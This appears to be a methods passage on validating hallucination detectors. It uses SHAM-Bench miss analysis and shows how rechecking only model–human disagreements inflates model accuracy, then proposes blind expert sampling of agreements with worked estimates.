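When a model and a human label disagree, *SHAM-Bench* uses another model to decide which is wrong. It ran GPT-5-mini on its combined collections, which contain 10,066 spans marked by people. GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 of these. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 missed spans by the likely reason for the disagreement.

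| Reason for the miss | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | 1,615 |
| Claim broader or stronger than the source allows | 14% | 353 |
| Specific detail missing from the source | 11% | 278 |
| Information assigned to the wrong person, source or context | 7% | 177 |
| Unsupported opinion, such as "cozy" | 3% | 76 |

A mark counts as a labelling error here if the source supports the marked words, if they are a fair paraphrase or modest inference, or if the mark is faulty, such as a duplicate or fragment. The other four categories are real detector failures.

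GPT-5-mini found 75% of the errors marked in the original labels. Removing the 1,615 supposed labelling errors raises this to 89% (7,542 of 8,451). The improvement depends entirely on GPT-5.4's classifications, which no expert checked. Both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same subtle errors, in which case GPT-5.4 would tend to wrongly classify GPT-5-mini's misses as labelling errors. The researchers call the proportions approximate. They classified only the human marks that the detector missed, so the 64% does not account for errors that the annotators overlooked.

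### Validating models with labels that models correct

Researchers decide whether to trust a model judge by comparing its labels with human labels. The human labels have known faults, so researchers correct them, often by rechecking only those that differ from a model's. They may then use the corrected labels to validate model judges again.

This procedure favours the models even if the people who recheck the labels are careful and impartial. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, each text was either consistent or inconsistent with its source, so overturning a human label always meant adopting the models' verdict. Let d be the share of texts on which the models and the labels disagree, and e the share on which experts overturn the label. The models' measured accuracy is then

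before correction: 1 − d

after correction: 1 − d + e

For the summaries from Maynez and colleagues, this raises the score from 60.6% to 77.5%. Some of the rise is deserved, since the experts judged the texts without seeing the labels. But the recheck could not have lowered the score. If both the models and the label are wrong on a further share s of the texts, the true accuracy is 1 − d + e − s, and rechecking disagreements gives no information about s.

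There is still good reason to check the details that a model flags as unsupported. If an annotator misses such a detail, the annotations contain no record of it, but a model can flag it so that anyone can check it against the source. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found 128 faulty summaries among 500 accepted ones, which would otherwise have counted as faithful.

A model's objection to a human label is weak evidence that the human made an error. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, more than half of the objections were wrong. Even when several models agree, they may share a bias, such as overlooking true additions. Some objections also result from the models' instructions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, told their model judges to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, a rule the original annotators may not have followed.

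### Checking agreements as well as disagreements

A way out of this circle is to have experts also check a random sample of the items on which the model and the human label agree. Suppose a person and a model have each judged 1,000 sentences, and they disagree on 100. The experts judge all 100, together with 300 of the other 900 chosen at random. They see the source and the sentence, but not the earlier verdicts or which group the sentence came from. The estimated number of wrong human labels is

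h + A × k / n

Here h is the number of disagreements in which the experts reject the human label, A is the number of agreements, n is the number of agreements sampled, and k is the number of those in which both verdicts were wrong. Suppose the experts reject the human label in 45 of 100 disagreements and find 6 shared errors in a sample of 300 of the 900 agreements. The estimated number of wrong human labels is then 45 + 900 × 6 / 300, or 63. The model was wrong in the other 55 disagreements, so the estimate for its errors is 55 + 18, or 73. Rechecking only the disagreements would have given 45 and 55.

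The sample has to be fairly large because shared errors are rare. If 300 of the 900 agreements are checked and 6 turn out to be shared errors, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 7 to 39. The experts also need to work without the model's highlights or suggestions, which could lead them to miss the same errors as the model. The results should include the experts' disagreements, since the two researchers who rechecked labels for Nahum and colleagues initially agreed on only 76% of the texts. Planting a few known errors in the sample would show how much the experts miss.

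Researchers can also correct a model's count of unsupported details by having experts annotate a random sample of the texts. Suppose a model finds an average of 1.5 per report in 10,000 basketball reports. On 200 of these reports chosen at random, the model finds an average of 1.4 and experts find 2.1. Adding the difference of 0.7 to the model's overall average gives an estimate of 2.2 per report, and experts have to annotate only 2% of the texts. The correction works only for reports like those in the sample, so a researcher who compares two generators needs a separate expert-annotated sample for each.
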